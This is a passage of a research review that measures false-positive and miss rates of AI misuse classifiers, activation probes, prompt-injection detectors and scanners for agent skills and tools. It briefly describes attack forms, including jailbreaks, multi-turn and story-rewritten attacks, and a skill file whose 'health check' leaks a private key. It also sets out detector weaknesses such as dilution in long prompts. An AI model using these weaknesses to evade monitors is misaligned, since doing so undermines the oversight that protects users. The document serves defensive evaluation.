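| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes, without coding | yes, coding only | 33,132 |
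| Short borderline prompts | yes | no | yes | about 149 |
| Borderline conversations | yes | no | yes | about 61 |
| Long coding prompts | no | no | yes | 812 |

The two approximate sizes are inferred from the published percentages. The training data has only 3,175 items, including 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 conversations. The 41 conversations may include both attacks and benign exchanges, so the probes had very few examples of harmless security discussions to learn from. A separate list of sample sizes also includes validation items for conversations and long prompts, so the division may have been less strict than it appears in the table.

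### How the threshold was chosen

Each detector has several error rates, one for every benign or malicious set. Kramár and colleagues combine them into a weighted average:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ·errorᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 2 for false positives on borderline prompts and 5 for missed attacks. False positives on ordinary prompts have the largest weight because attacks are very rare and the researchers wanted to flag almost no unrelated requests. They accepted occasional flags on borderline prompts.

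The threshold is the score that gives the lowest weighted error on the validation data. Since that data contains only ordinary prompts and short attacks, the researchers in effect minimised

(50·FPR + 5·miss rate) ÷ 55,

where the miss rate is one minus recall. Lowering the FPR by 0.1 percentage points is then worth up to one extra point of missed attacks. The weight of 2 for borderline prompts had no influence on the threshold and affects only the final scores.

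The 10-to-1 weights apply to error rates, so they don't make a single false positive ten times as bad as a single missed attack. If 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, there are 999 benign requests for every attack, and one missed attack counts about as much as 100 false positives. If 1 in 100,000 is malicious, one missed attack counts about as much as 10,000 false positives.

The published overall scores fit the formula only if the error rates are first averaged within each of the three groups (ordinary prompts, borderline prompts and attacks). For Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted detector, the averages are 0.5%, 16.9% and 11.5%, which gives (50 × 0.5 + 2 × 16.9 + 5 × 11.5) ÷ 57, or about 2.0%, matching the published score. Long coding prompts count as ordinary prompts in this calculation.

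### Turning token scores into one score

A probe gets a separate set of activations for every token, and the designs differ mainly in how they combine them. Let xⱼ be the activations at token j, taken from a layer halfway through the model, and n the number of tokens. The mean probe learns one list of weights w and averages the token scores:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

The other designs first pass xⱼ through a small neural network, which produces yⱼ. They then use several "heads", each with its own learned weights, and add up the results. In an attention probe, each head h has weights vₕ for scoring a token and weights qₕ for deciding how much that token counts:

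f = Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)]

This is still an average, but tokens that the head treats as important count for more. MultiMax instead keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The maximum-of-rolling-means probe is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, with αⱼ as the attention weight of token j and vⱼ as its score, the average for the window that ends at token t is

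v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ ÷ Σ αⱼ, with both sums running from j = t − 9 to t,

and the head's result is maxₜ v̄ₜ. A single odd token has less influence here than in MultiMax, unless the attention weights favour it strongly.

Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 candidates, the search produced a more elaborate design that uses both the highest and the lowest values across the prompt. Because the search used some long prompts to compare candidates, this probe's results on long prompts are less independent than those of the other probes.

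### False positives and missed attacks

The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They compared the probes with three prompted Gemini models. The first table gives the FPRs. The published rates have no error bars, so the brackets show 95% Wilson intervals calculated here from the implied counts.

| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts | Short borderline prompts | Borderline conversations | Long coding prompts |
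|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 1.05% | 11.4% (7–18%) | 8.2% (4–18%) | 0.5% (0.2–1.3%) |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% (6–16%) | 3.3% (1–11%) | 0% (0–0.5%) |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 4.7% (2–9%) | 3.3% (1–11%) | 7.8% (6.1–9.8%) |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 6.7% (4–12%) | 11.5% (6–22%) | 1.2% (0.7–2.3%) |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 5.4% (3–10%) | 6.6% (3–16%) | 1.7% (1.0–2.9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% (9–21%) | 19.7% (12–31%) | 0.7% (0.3–1.6%) |
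| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 6.7% (4–12%) | 13.1% (7–24%) | 0.2% (0.1–0.9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 25.5% (19–33%) | 14.8% (8–26%) | 0.2% (0.1–0.9%) |

If the test used all 33,132 ordinary prompts, the sampling error in the first column's rates is about 0.1 percentage points or less. These rates are low for every detector, which is encouraging because the threshold came from non-coding prompts. But the probes' training data already included benign code, from another Google service's coding traffic. The FPR on the validation prompts is also missing, so it is unclear how much the FPR changed between the two kinds of traffic.

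Borderline prompts are much harder to classify. The rolling-means probe flags them about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flags them almost 50 times as often. The borderline set has only 61 conversations, so most of the differences in that column could be due to chance, but it is large enough to show that Flash Lite flags far more benign security requests than the best probes do.

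The detectors differ more in their miss rates.

| Detector | Short attacks | Attacks over several turns | Attacks in long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 30.5% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
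| AlphaEvolve's probe | 9.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 27.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |

The sampling error is at most about 5 percentage points either way for short and rewritten attacks, and 6.5 for attacks over several turns or in long prompts. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts all derive from the same short attacks, so their large number makes the jailbreak column look more precise than it is.

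Flash misses the fewest multi-turn attacks but flags the most borderline conversations. This may partly be because it treats security discussions more strictly in general, not because it is better at distinguishing attacks from borderline conversations. Kramár and colleagues also tried eight alternatives to the original instructions for the prompted models. Some lowered the false-positive rate and others lowered the miss rate, but none lowered both.

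The intervals above account only for chance in the choice of test prompts. For the probes, the researchers found that the main source of error was the random starting point of training. Their error bars for the overall weighted error show how much it would vary if they trained another 100 versions of each probe and picked the best again. On this measure, the rolling-means probe and AlphaEvolve's probe were statistically indistinguishable, and both clearly beat the mean probe.

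The FPRs also depend heavily on the weight given to missed attacks. In an earlier version of the study, that weight was 1 instead of 5, and the researchers raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. For the rolling-means probe, the two settings gave these results:

| Rolling-means probe | Weight of 5 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| FPR, short borderline prompts | 6.7% | 2.0% |
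| FPR, borderline conversations | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| FPR, long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% |

The lower weight cuts the FPR by roughly 70% or more on every benign set, but the probe then misses almost twice as many short attacks. A programmer who sends 100 ordinary short prompts a day would expect a false positive about every day and a half at the higher weight and every five days at the lower one. Google may use a different setting.

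### Why long prompts are different

A detector that flags a prompt because of its highest-scoring passage has more chances to make a mistake when the prompt is longer. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate windows of ten tokens. If each harmless window has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and the windows are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

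1 − (1 − 0.000001)^90,000 ≈ 8.6%.

For a 1,000-token prompt, which has 100 such windows, it is only 0.01%. The same threshold can therefore work well on short prompts and badly on long ones, even when no passage in the long prompts is more suspicious than those in the short ones.

Averaging has the opposite problem because the harmless text dilutes an attack. Suppose a prompt contains a 50-token malicious request, and the attention probe gives each of those tokens 148 times the weight of any other token. In a 1,000-token prompt, the request gets about 89% of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, it gets less than 1%, so its score hardly affects the result.

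The results fit both explanations. The attention probe flagged none of the 812 long benign prompts but missed 87.9% of the long attacks, while MultiMax flagged 7.8% of the benign prompts and missed 0.4% of the attacks. A probe trained with attention weights but run with maxima flagged 44.0% of the long benign prompts and missed no long attacks. The attention probe's errors on long prompts were therefore all missed attacks, although Kramár and colleagues say when introducing MultiMax that attention probes overtrigger on long prompts.

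MultiMax's 7.8% is close to the illustration's 8.6% only by coincidence, and the assumption of independence doesn't hold. If the short coding prompts average 10,000 tokens, which is a generous estimate, the long ones are 90 times as long. If every stretch of text were independent, MultiMax's FPR would then rise from 0.3% to about 24%, and the rolling-means probe's from 0.7% to about 47%. A lower average would make these predicted rates even higher. The actual rates on long prompts are 7.8% and 1.2%. Code in one repository is repetitive, so if one passage doesn't trigger the detector, the next probably won't either.

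Taking a maximum can still produce many false positives on long prompts. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 1.1% of the short coding prompts but 82.1% of the long ones. A developer who tested only short prompts would have missed this. The overall error of probes run with maxima also varied widely between random starting points, so another training run could have produced a very different rate.

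Training on long prompts also helped. An attention probe trained on them flagged 1.2% of the long benign prompts and missed 1.3% of the long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The rolling-means probe did nearly as well on long prompts after training only on short ones.

These tests use extremely long prompts that make ordinary coding requests. None of the sets contains long borderline prompts, such as the full source code of a network scanner, in which many passages would resemble an attack. A security team may therefore see a false positive rate far above 1.2%. The sets also lack prompts of intermediate length, which are probably more common.

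### Cascades

Prompted language models did better than many of the probes, but running one on every request is expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a cascade with a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. For a probe score s, the cascade

- passes the request if s ≤ τ₁,
- asks the language model if τ₁ < s < τ₂,
- flags the request if s ≥ τ₂.

The language model can correct the probe only in the middle range. The cascade's FPR is therefore the share of benign requests that score at least τ₂, plus the share in the middle range multiplied by the language model's FPR on those requests. For example, if 0.1% of benign requests score at least τ₂, 3% fall in the middle range and the language model flags 10% of those, the cascade's FPR is 0.1% + 0.3% = 0.4%. The language model's FPR is probably higher in the middle range than on average, because the probe sends it the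 difficult cases.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a cascade that sends every request to the language model. They can save calls by letting the probe pass the lowest-scoring requests or flag the highest-scoring ones. At each step, an algorithm takes the option that adds the least weighted error per call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

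Combining the rolling-means probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. A probe alone costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so the combined cost implies that roughly 2% of requests went to Flash, if those requests were of average length. For the setting with the lowest error, Kramár and colleagues give this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

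The advantage in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Most of the cascades the researchers compared have overlapping confidence intervals, and they plotted the results by trying different thresholds on the test data. They argue that this isn't a problem because they varied only one parameter, but the best point picked this way still tends to look slightly better than it is. They also summarise the cascades by weighted error, which doesn't show whether the FPR fell on ordinary code, on borderline prompts or on neither.

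### Anthropic's rates on live traffic

Google's rates come from test sets, while those of Cunningham and colleagues come from Anthropic's live traffic. The Anthropic classifiers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks, so a low false-positive rate is easier to achieve on programming work, which rarely resembles a request for such weapons.

Their final system is also a cascade, but a high probe score never blocks a request by itself. If the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted combination of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). The researchers ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about 1 in 110 of the escalated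 cases.

Long answers pose the same problem as long prompts, because the system checks an answer while the model is writing it and one flag blocks the rest of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and use a running average after training. Without this, a misleadingly high score on one token could block a harmless answer.

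| Anthropic system | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with a probe | 0.050% |

The developers calibrated the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused less than that in production. The calibration transferred less well to scientific questions. When the researchers set a probe and two separate classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did.

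According to the paper, 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, including any real attempts at misuse, although Anthropic's post about the same system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The post also reports an 87% reduction from the original system, measured against the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers*. That 0.38% is an increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, with a margin of error of nearly 0.2 percentage points either way. Compared with the 0.073% that the newer paper gives for the previous generation, the reduction is only about 32%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones, but it uses much less compute and resisted attacks better.

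The main text of the paper has no separate rate for coding traffic, but the overall figure limits what that rate could be. At most 0.1% of coding queries were flagged if coding made up half of all queries, and at most 0.5% if it made up a tenth. These limits don't apply to Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, such as those on Fable 5, which the company deliberately set to block some benign requests.

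### What outsiders cannot check

The traffic, borderline prompts and attacks in the Gemini study are private. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results, but outside researchers can't reread the 149 borderline prompts to check whether the flagged ones were harmless. Outside researchers also can't measure how similar the training and test prompts are, which is a serious gap because detectors easily learn shortcuts from their datasets.

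The researchers repeated part of the work with public data and an open model, Gemma-2 9B. The attention probe and AlphaEvolve's probe both had median AUCs of about 0.98. But the public datasets cover subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news, so they don't test how often a probe flags benign code.

All the cyber results come from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe depends on the activations of the model it was trained on, so developers have to retrain and retest it for each new model. The detectors read only the input, so the results don't show how often a detector that also reads the model's answer would flag benign requests.

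The study doesn't give the design, threshold or false positive rate of the probes that Google deployed. That rate can't be inferred from the test results, because changing only the weight on missed attacks raised the rolling-means probe's false positive rate on ordinary code from 0.2% to 0.7%.

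## Released detectors retested on benign tools, skills and tool outputs

Google's test prompts are private, but researchers can download many other detectors for free and run them on benign material that the developers never used. Several 2026 studies did this with detectors that screen what an AI agent reads. Most of these detectors protect the user from other people's attacks, but their false positives affect a programmer in much the same way as those of misuse classifiers, because the agent loses something it needs or stops working.

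### What a coding agent reads

A coding agent repeatedly calls a tool, adds the result to the text the model sees, and decides what to do next. Much of this text comes from people the user doesn't know.

A tool is a program that the agent can call, such as one that searches a database. Users install tools from public platforms, and the code runs on their own machines with the agent's privileges. It can often read the files that hold passwords and access keys.

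A skill file extends what an agent can do. It usually has a header describing when to load it, followed by instructions and often scripts for the agent to run. *SkillGate* gives an example of a malicious skill file whose stated purpose is to explain a numerical library, but which includes a "health check" that sends the user's private key to an attacker.

Tool outputs range from whole files and web pages to short confirmations, and attackers can plant instructions there too.

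Scanners usually check a tool or a skill once, before installation, so a false positive blocks one installation. A detector for tool outputs runs at every step and can produce another false positive each time.

### Fifteen prompt-injection detectors

In October 2026, Liu retested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors, none of them his own, in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. To get outputs that are certain to be benign, he replayed the correct sequence of tool calls supplied with each task in two agent benchmarks, with no attack present and no language model involved. AgentDojo supplied 339 outputs from 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and team chat. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, supplied 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks. The benign labels are much more reliable than labels on borderline prompts because nobody had to judge intent.

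The table shows ten of the detectors. The false positive rates (FPRs) are for each detector's default threshold. The last column instead uses a threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on the AgentDojo attack test. "Ordinary text" is a mixture of emails, educational web pages and READMEs, the introductory pages of software projects.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary text | FPR, AgentDojo outputs | FPR, τ-bench outputs | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% FPR |
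|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 61.1% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 73.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 69.4% |
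| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0% | 0.7% | 82.2% |

The flagged outputs contain no instructions. PIGuard, for example, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message that says only that a password has been updated.

A detector's false positive rate on ordinary text is a poor predictor of its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of ordinary text but almost no tool outputs. A team that compared the two on web pages and emails could easily pick the wrong one for an agent.

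The two agent benchmarks agree much better with each other. Kendall's rank correlation between the detectors' FPRs on them is 0.67, which means that, ignoring ties, about five in six pairs of detectors are in the same order on both. Liu therefore calls false-positive behaviour on tool outputs a stable property of a detector.

The detectors' ranking was much more consistent across benchmarks than their false positive rates (FPRs). From AgentDojo to τ-bench, ProtectAI v2's FPR more than doubled, Prismor's rose sevenfold, and Prompt Guard 1's fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. A team could use one agent benchmark to rule out the worst detectors, but it would still have to measure the FPR on its own agent's outputs.

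The detectors that raised few false alarms in this test can still catch attacks. Prompt Guard 2, which also raised no false alarms on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, caught 69.4% of the AgentDojo attacks at an FPR of 1%. Its recall is probably somewhat lower at the default threshold, which is stricter. ProtectAI v1, by contrast, has an FPR on AgentDojo that seems low, at 3.5%, but at an FPR of 1% it caught only 0.7% of the attacks, slightly worse than flagging outputs at random.

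None of these outputs comes from a coding tool. A compiler's error messages, a log file or a page of source code may be as far from a detector's training data as AgentDojo's bank records are, or much further. Both benchmarks are also simulations with short, tidy outputs.

### From flagged outputs to stopped tasks

Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of benign outputs, which blocked 69.1% of tasks. Tasks average about 3.5 outputs. If every task had that many and the errors were independent, the detector would block about 71% of tasks, which is close to the actual figure.

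Two other detectors with similar rates per output stopped fewer tasks.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | Tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 102 of 339 (30.1%) | 67 of 97 (69.1%) |
| PIGuard | 100 of 339 (29.5%) | 58 of 97 (59.8%) |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 108 of 339 (31.9%) | 52 of 97 (53.6%) |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged the most outputs but stopped the fewest tasks, so its errors must be concentrated in particular tasks. All three detectors were run on the same outputs, so differences in task length can't explain this. With only 97 tasks, though, chance could account for part of the difference.

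The 69.1% is closer to the share of tasks interrupted than to the share that fail, because it counts every task with a flag, and a flag does not always ruin the task. In some deployments the software only removes the flagged output, and an agent that never sees the message "Password updated" might continue or check again. In others the software stops and asks a person, who can quickly approve the output.

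Coding sessions usually have far more than 3.5 tool outputs. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model falsely flagged 0.6% of outputs on AgentDojo. At that rate, a session with 50 outputs would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag if errors were independent. The model flagged none of the 1,533 τ-bench outputs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 0.24%, which would give the same session about an 11% chance.

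### Formatting and familiar inputs

PIGuard is a finished product whose false positive rate (FPR) can be compared inside and outside its training distribution. Its public training data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, the benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted attacks. At the default threshold, its FPR was 0.2% on 1,200 benign BIPIA inputs, 11.0% on the τ-bench outputs and 29.5% on the AgentDojo outputs. The last two rates are roughly 50 and 150 times the BIPIA rate. ProtectAI v2 flagged 12.6% of the same BIPIA inputs, so they are not easy for every detector.

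PIGuard's low false positive rate on BIPIA may be partly due to memorised examples. Liu found 31% of the clean emails and 22% of the clean code samples word for word in PIGuard's training data. But PIGuard also passed nearly all of the other benign inputs, which were the majority, so it seems to have learned what BIPIA inputs look like in general.

Formatting alone accounts for many of the false positives. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of benign README excerpts, the text in the study closest to what a coding agent reads, but 5.6% after Liu removed the markup for tables, links and images. The same change cut ProtectAI v2's rate from 9.8% to 4.2%. AgentDojo's outputs are in YAML, a format that puts a label before every value. In the test that included attacks, removing the labels cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed its recall at the default threshold.

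A setting that the operator controls can affect the false positive rate even more. Sheltron needs a label for the type of text it classifies. It flagged 4.4% of the τ-bench outputs when Liu labeled them as tool results and 85.6% when he labeled the same outputs "other". A tester who overlooked this setting would have reported a much higher false positive rate.

Training on agent data doesn't fully explain why some detectors flag fewer benign inputs than others. The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on attacks planted in documents and tool responses, and it has the best results overall. But Sheltron's developers also report training it on agent inputs, and it flagged 10.6% of the AgentDojo outputs. Prompt Guard 2 has false positive rates near zero, though its documentation mentions no such training.

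### Skill files

*SkillGate* (July 2026) tests its own scanner and two existing ones, ClawVet and Cisco's SkillScanner, on 1,500 real skill files from public repositories, all labelled benign, and 150 malicious ones written by hand. ClawVet applies 54 patterns. SkillScanner combines pattern rules with analysis of how a program behaves, and can also use a language model.

The SkillGate scanner first searches each file for 530 patterns, such as a command that reads a file of cloud credentials. It treats files with no matches, about two-thirds of the test files, as benign. For the others, it sends the passages around the matches to a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which classifies them as malicious or benign.

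| Scanner | FPR, 1,500 benign skills | Recall, 150 malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 1.13% | 76.9% |
| SkillGate's patterns without the language model | 27.1% | 90.0% |
| ClawVet | 50.4% | 89.3% |
| SkillScanner, findings of medium severity or above | 17.4% | 47.3% |
| SkillScanner, high severity or above | 1.27% | 6.7% |
| SkillScanner, critical severity only | 0.60% | 4.7% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 0.73% | 18.0% |

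The FPR column is meaningful only alongside the recall column. A scanner that flagged a random 1% of all files would have an FPR of only 1%, but its recall would also be 1%. SkillScanner comes close to this at its stricter settings. When only high and critical findings count, its FPR is nearly the same as SkillGate's, but it catches 10 of the 150 malicious files, while SkillGate catches about 115. When SkillScanner uses a language model, it has a lower FPR than SkillGate but still misses more than four in five malicious files.

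SkillGate's patterns alone would flag 406 benign files, but its language model clears all but about 17 of them. The model also clears about 20 malicious files that the patterns had caught. In all three tools, pattern matching alone has a high FPR whenever the threshold is low enough to catch many attacks.

The researchers sorted SkillGate's remaining false positives by hand and found that most came from base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary letters and digits. Attackers use it to hide commands from scanners, but programmers also routinely use it to put images or keys into text, so it appears in many code examples and much technical documentation. The language model treated encoded blocks as suspicious when their purpose wasn't clear.

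The 1.13% is an average of three runs on the same files, which produced 7, 24 and 20 false positives, or 0.5% to 1.6%. The language model doesn't always give the same verdict on a file, and its provider may have updated it during the three weeks of testing. Only about seven files were flagged in all three runs.

*SkillGate* plays down most of these errors because only about three of the 17 were severe enough for a hard block, while the others would go into quarantine. But according to the paper's description of its install command, quarantine also aborts the installation. A programmer would therefore probably lose access to many of the quarantined cases too, at least until someone reviewed them.

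The developers of one scanner ran this comparison, so its fairness to the others matters. They gave ClawVet the threshold that worked best on the test files themselves, an advantage SkillGate didn't have. However, the best threshold for a combined score such as F1 isn't the best for avoiding false positives, and ClawVet's 50.4% FPR reflects that choice. If ClawVet flagged only critical findings, its FPR would be 2.6%, though the paper gives no recall for this setting. In any case, ClawVet ranks files poorly. Its precision averaged over all thresholds is 0.144, compared with about 0.09 for a random ranking.

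### The code of real tools

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on program code. To study malicious tools, which they generated with language models, they collected 10,573 real Python tools from public platforms. They set aside 4,846 of these, from 1,147 repositories, as a benign set. The malicious set has 1,300 standalone tools and 5,727 "Trojans", which are other real tools with malicious code inserted.

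The scanners include VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus engines, and Bandit and Semgrep, two general tools for finding suspicious or insecure code. Three others, Tencent A.I.G, AntGroup MCPScan and Cisco MCP Scanner, were designed for agent tools and use language models. The rates below are calculated from published results for separate categories of tools and attacks.

| Scanner | Benign repositories flagged | Standalone malicious tools caught | Trojans caught |
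|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 0.6% | 30% | 37% |
| Semgrep | 17% | 1% | 43% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 36% | 15% | 37% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 38% | 41% | 37% |
| Bandit | 63% | 59% | 86% |
| Any of the six | 66% | 74% | 92% |

VirusTotal had a false positive rate of zero, but it is nearly useless here. Although Hu and colleagues counted a tool as flagged if even one antivirus engine flagged it, the engines missed every standalone malicious tool and detected only 4 of the 1,300 Trojans checked. The test also didn't measure false positives from antivirus software that monitors a coding agent while it runs.

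The two agent-tool scanners from Tencent and AntGroup flagged roughly 30% to over 50% of benign repositories in most categories. Overall, they flagged almost the same share of Trojans as of benign repositories. A Trojan is mostly a real tool, so a scanner that flags more than a third of real tools will flag more than a third of Trojans even if it doesn't detect the malicious code. Still, AntGroup's scanner showed some real detection, catching 64% of the Trojans that send local files to an attacker.

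Semgrep's results suggest that the FPR per tool could be well above even these rates per repository. Semgrep flagged 1% of the standalone malicious tools but about 39% of the Trojans for twelve of the thirteen kinds of attack. Most of those flags must therefore have come from the original code, yet Semgrep flagged only 17% of the benign repositories. A likely reason is that repositories with many tools contain more code and so produce more matches. Each such repository counts once in the benign test, but its tools count separately among the Trojans.

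Cisco's scanner did far better on benign code, flagging only 7 of the 1,147 repositories, and it caught as many Trojans as the other two agent-tool scanners. It missed nearly all attacks of some types, such as those that tie up the computer's processors, but its results on other types show that a scanner can combine a low FPR with useful recall.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the flagged tools were benign. Two of them independently read the code of 200 tools that at least one scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour. If the 200 are a fair sample, at most about 1.8% of the flagged tools are malicious, far too few to change the FPRs. The reviewers could have missed well-hidden code, but hidden attacks in hundreds of the repositories are implausible.

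Bandit looks for insecure code, which careless but honest programmers often write. Many of the flags behind its 63% may therefore be correct warnings about security flaws, even though the code isn't malicious. Combining all the scanners produces more false positives, because each scanner adds its own.

### Generated skills

The scanner SkillFortify, introduced earlier, had no false positives on 270 benign skills. The likely reason is the skills themselves, which a program generated for tasks such as file management and data formatting. The result does not come from a scanner that rarely flags anything, since SkillFortify caught 92.6% of the malicious skills in the same test.

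*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, the SkillFortify paper, warns that skills from real installations would be a harder test, because legitimate skills routinely run interpreters (programs that execute code) and connect to the network. It treats this as the main threat to the result's validity outside the benchmark. Its 1.4% upper bound on the false positive rate applies only to skills from the same generator.

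SkillGate's first stage, which matches patterns, flagged 27.1% of real benign skills, which indicates how large the difference might be. SkillFortify works much like that stage in practice, because pattern matching alone accounts for every malicious skill it detected. The two tools use different patterns, so SkillFortify's false positive rate on real skills could be much lower than 27.1%, but it is unlikely to be zero.

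The paper also gives a mistaken explanation for the zero false positives, which it later corrects. SkillFortify mathematically guarantees that a skill it reports as safe can't use more access than it declares, within the behaviour that the analysis models. One passage claims that every flag therefore corresponds to a real violation. A later passage points out that the guarantee limits only what the analysis can miss. A cautious analysis should, if anything, produce more false positives.

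SkillFortify was never compared with other scanners on the same files. The paper compares SkillFortify's false positive rate of 0% with the 0% published for Snyk's scanner on 100 benign skills, but the two rates were measured on different files, so they don't show which scanner is better.

### Honest code that behaves like malware

Scanners have trouble with benign tools because useful programs need the same abilities as malicious ones. A deployment tool runs commands on other machines. An updater downloads a program and executes it. A tool that lists a user's cloud files has to read an access key and send it over the network. A program that steals keys does the same, and may differ only in the address it sends them to. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that AntGroup's scanner flagged 55% of file-handling repositories, compared with 26% of communication repositories.

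In *MALTOTAL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed false positives from their own detector, MalTotal, which looks for malicious code in open-source software. MalTotal first finds calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run commands, open network connections or write files. It then extracts the code that leads to each call and asks a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge that code's purpose.

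On labelled Python packages, MalTotal detected 96.9% of the malicious ones, and its published precision implies a false positive rate of about 4.3%. Zhao and colleagues found that some false positives came from system administration and automated testing software that builds commands while it runs and then executes them. Malware often does this to hide what it is about to do, but an administrator's script may do it because the command depends on the name of a machine.

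In an experiment on 500 samples, showing the language model whole functions instead of only the lines directly connected to the sensitive call raised its precision from 88.9% to 95.2%. The surrounding code includes comments and settings that can reveal an innocent purpose. But SkillGate's FPR was slightly higher when its language model read whole files (1.76%) than when it read extracts (1.13%), although the difference is within the variation between runs.

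These researchers also tested their own detector against rivals and decided what counted as a flag for each one. In their comparison, a detector called SAP had the highest precision on JavaScript packages, which implies a low FPR of about 0.4%, but it caught fewer than half of the malicious packages. On Python, Microsoft's Application Inspector flagged about 43% of the benign packages and only 17% of the malicious ones. This may be because large, legitimate libraries contain more sensitive function calls than a short piece of malware.

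Zhao and colleagues then ran MalTotal on about 120,000 GitHub repositories. It flagged 1,553, and security researchers reviewed them all by hand.

| Result of the review | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 564 |
| False positive | 502 |
| Described by its owner as security research, penetration testing or a malware collection | 487 |

Most of the 502 false positives were either legitimate utilities that closely resemble malware or "gray-ware", software on the border between legitimate and malicious. Remote-administration tools let a technician control a distant computer, which is also what an intruder wants. System monitors run commands to check on a machine, much as spyware does.

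The 502 errors give an FPR of about 0.4% and make up 32% of all flags. Zhao and colleagues count the 487 security repositories as neither false positives nor confirmed detections. Counting them as benign is reasonable for a detector of hidden malware, because their owners hide nothing. Doing so would double the FPR to about 0.8% and raise the share of flags that are wrong to 64%.

Neither rate can be used to predict the rate for an ordinary company's code. Zhao and colleagues took the 120,000 repositories from a list of projects with suspicious popularity, such as large numbers of apparently fake endorsements, because the list was likely to contain malware. It may include fewer or more than usual of the administration and testing tools that mislead MalTotal.

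## False positives in deployed coding assistants

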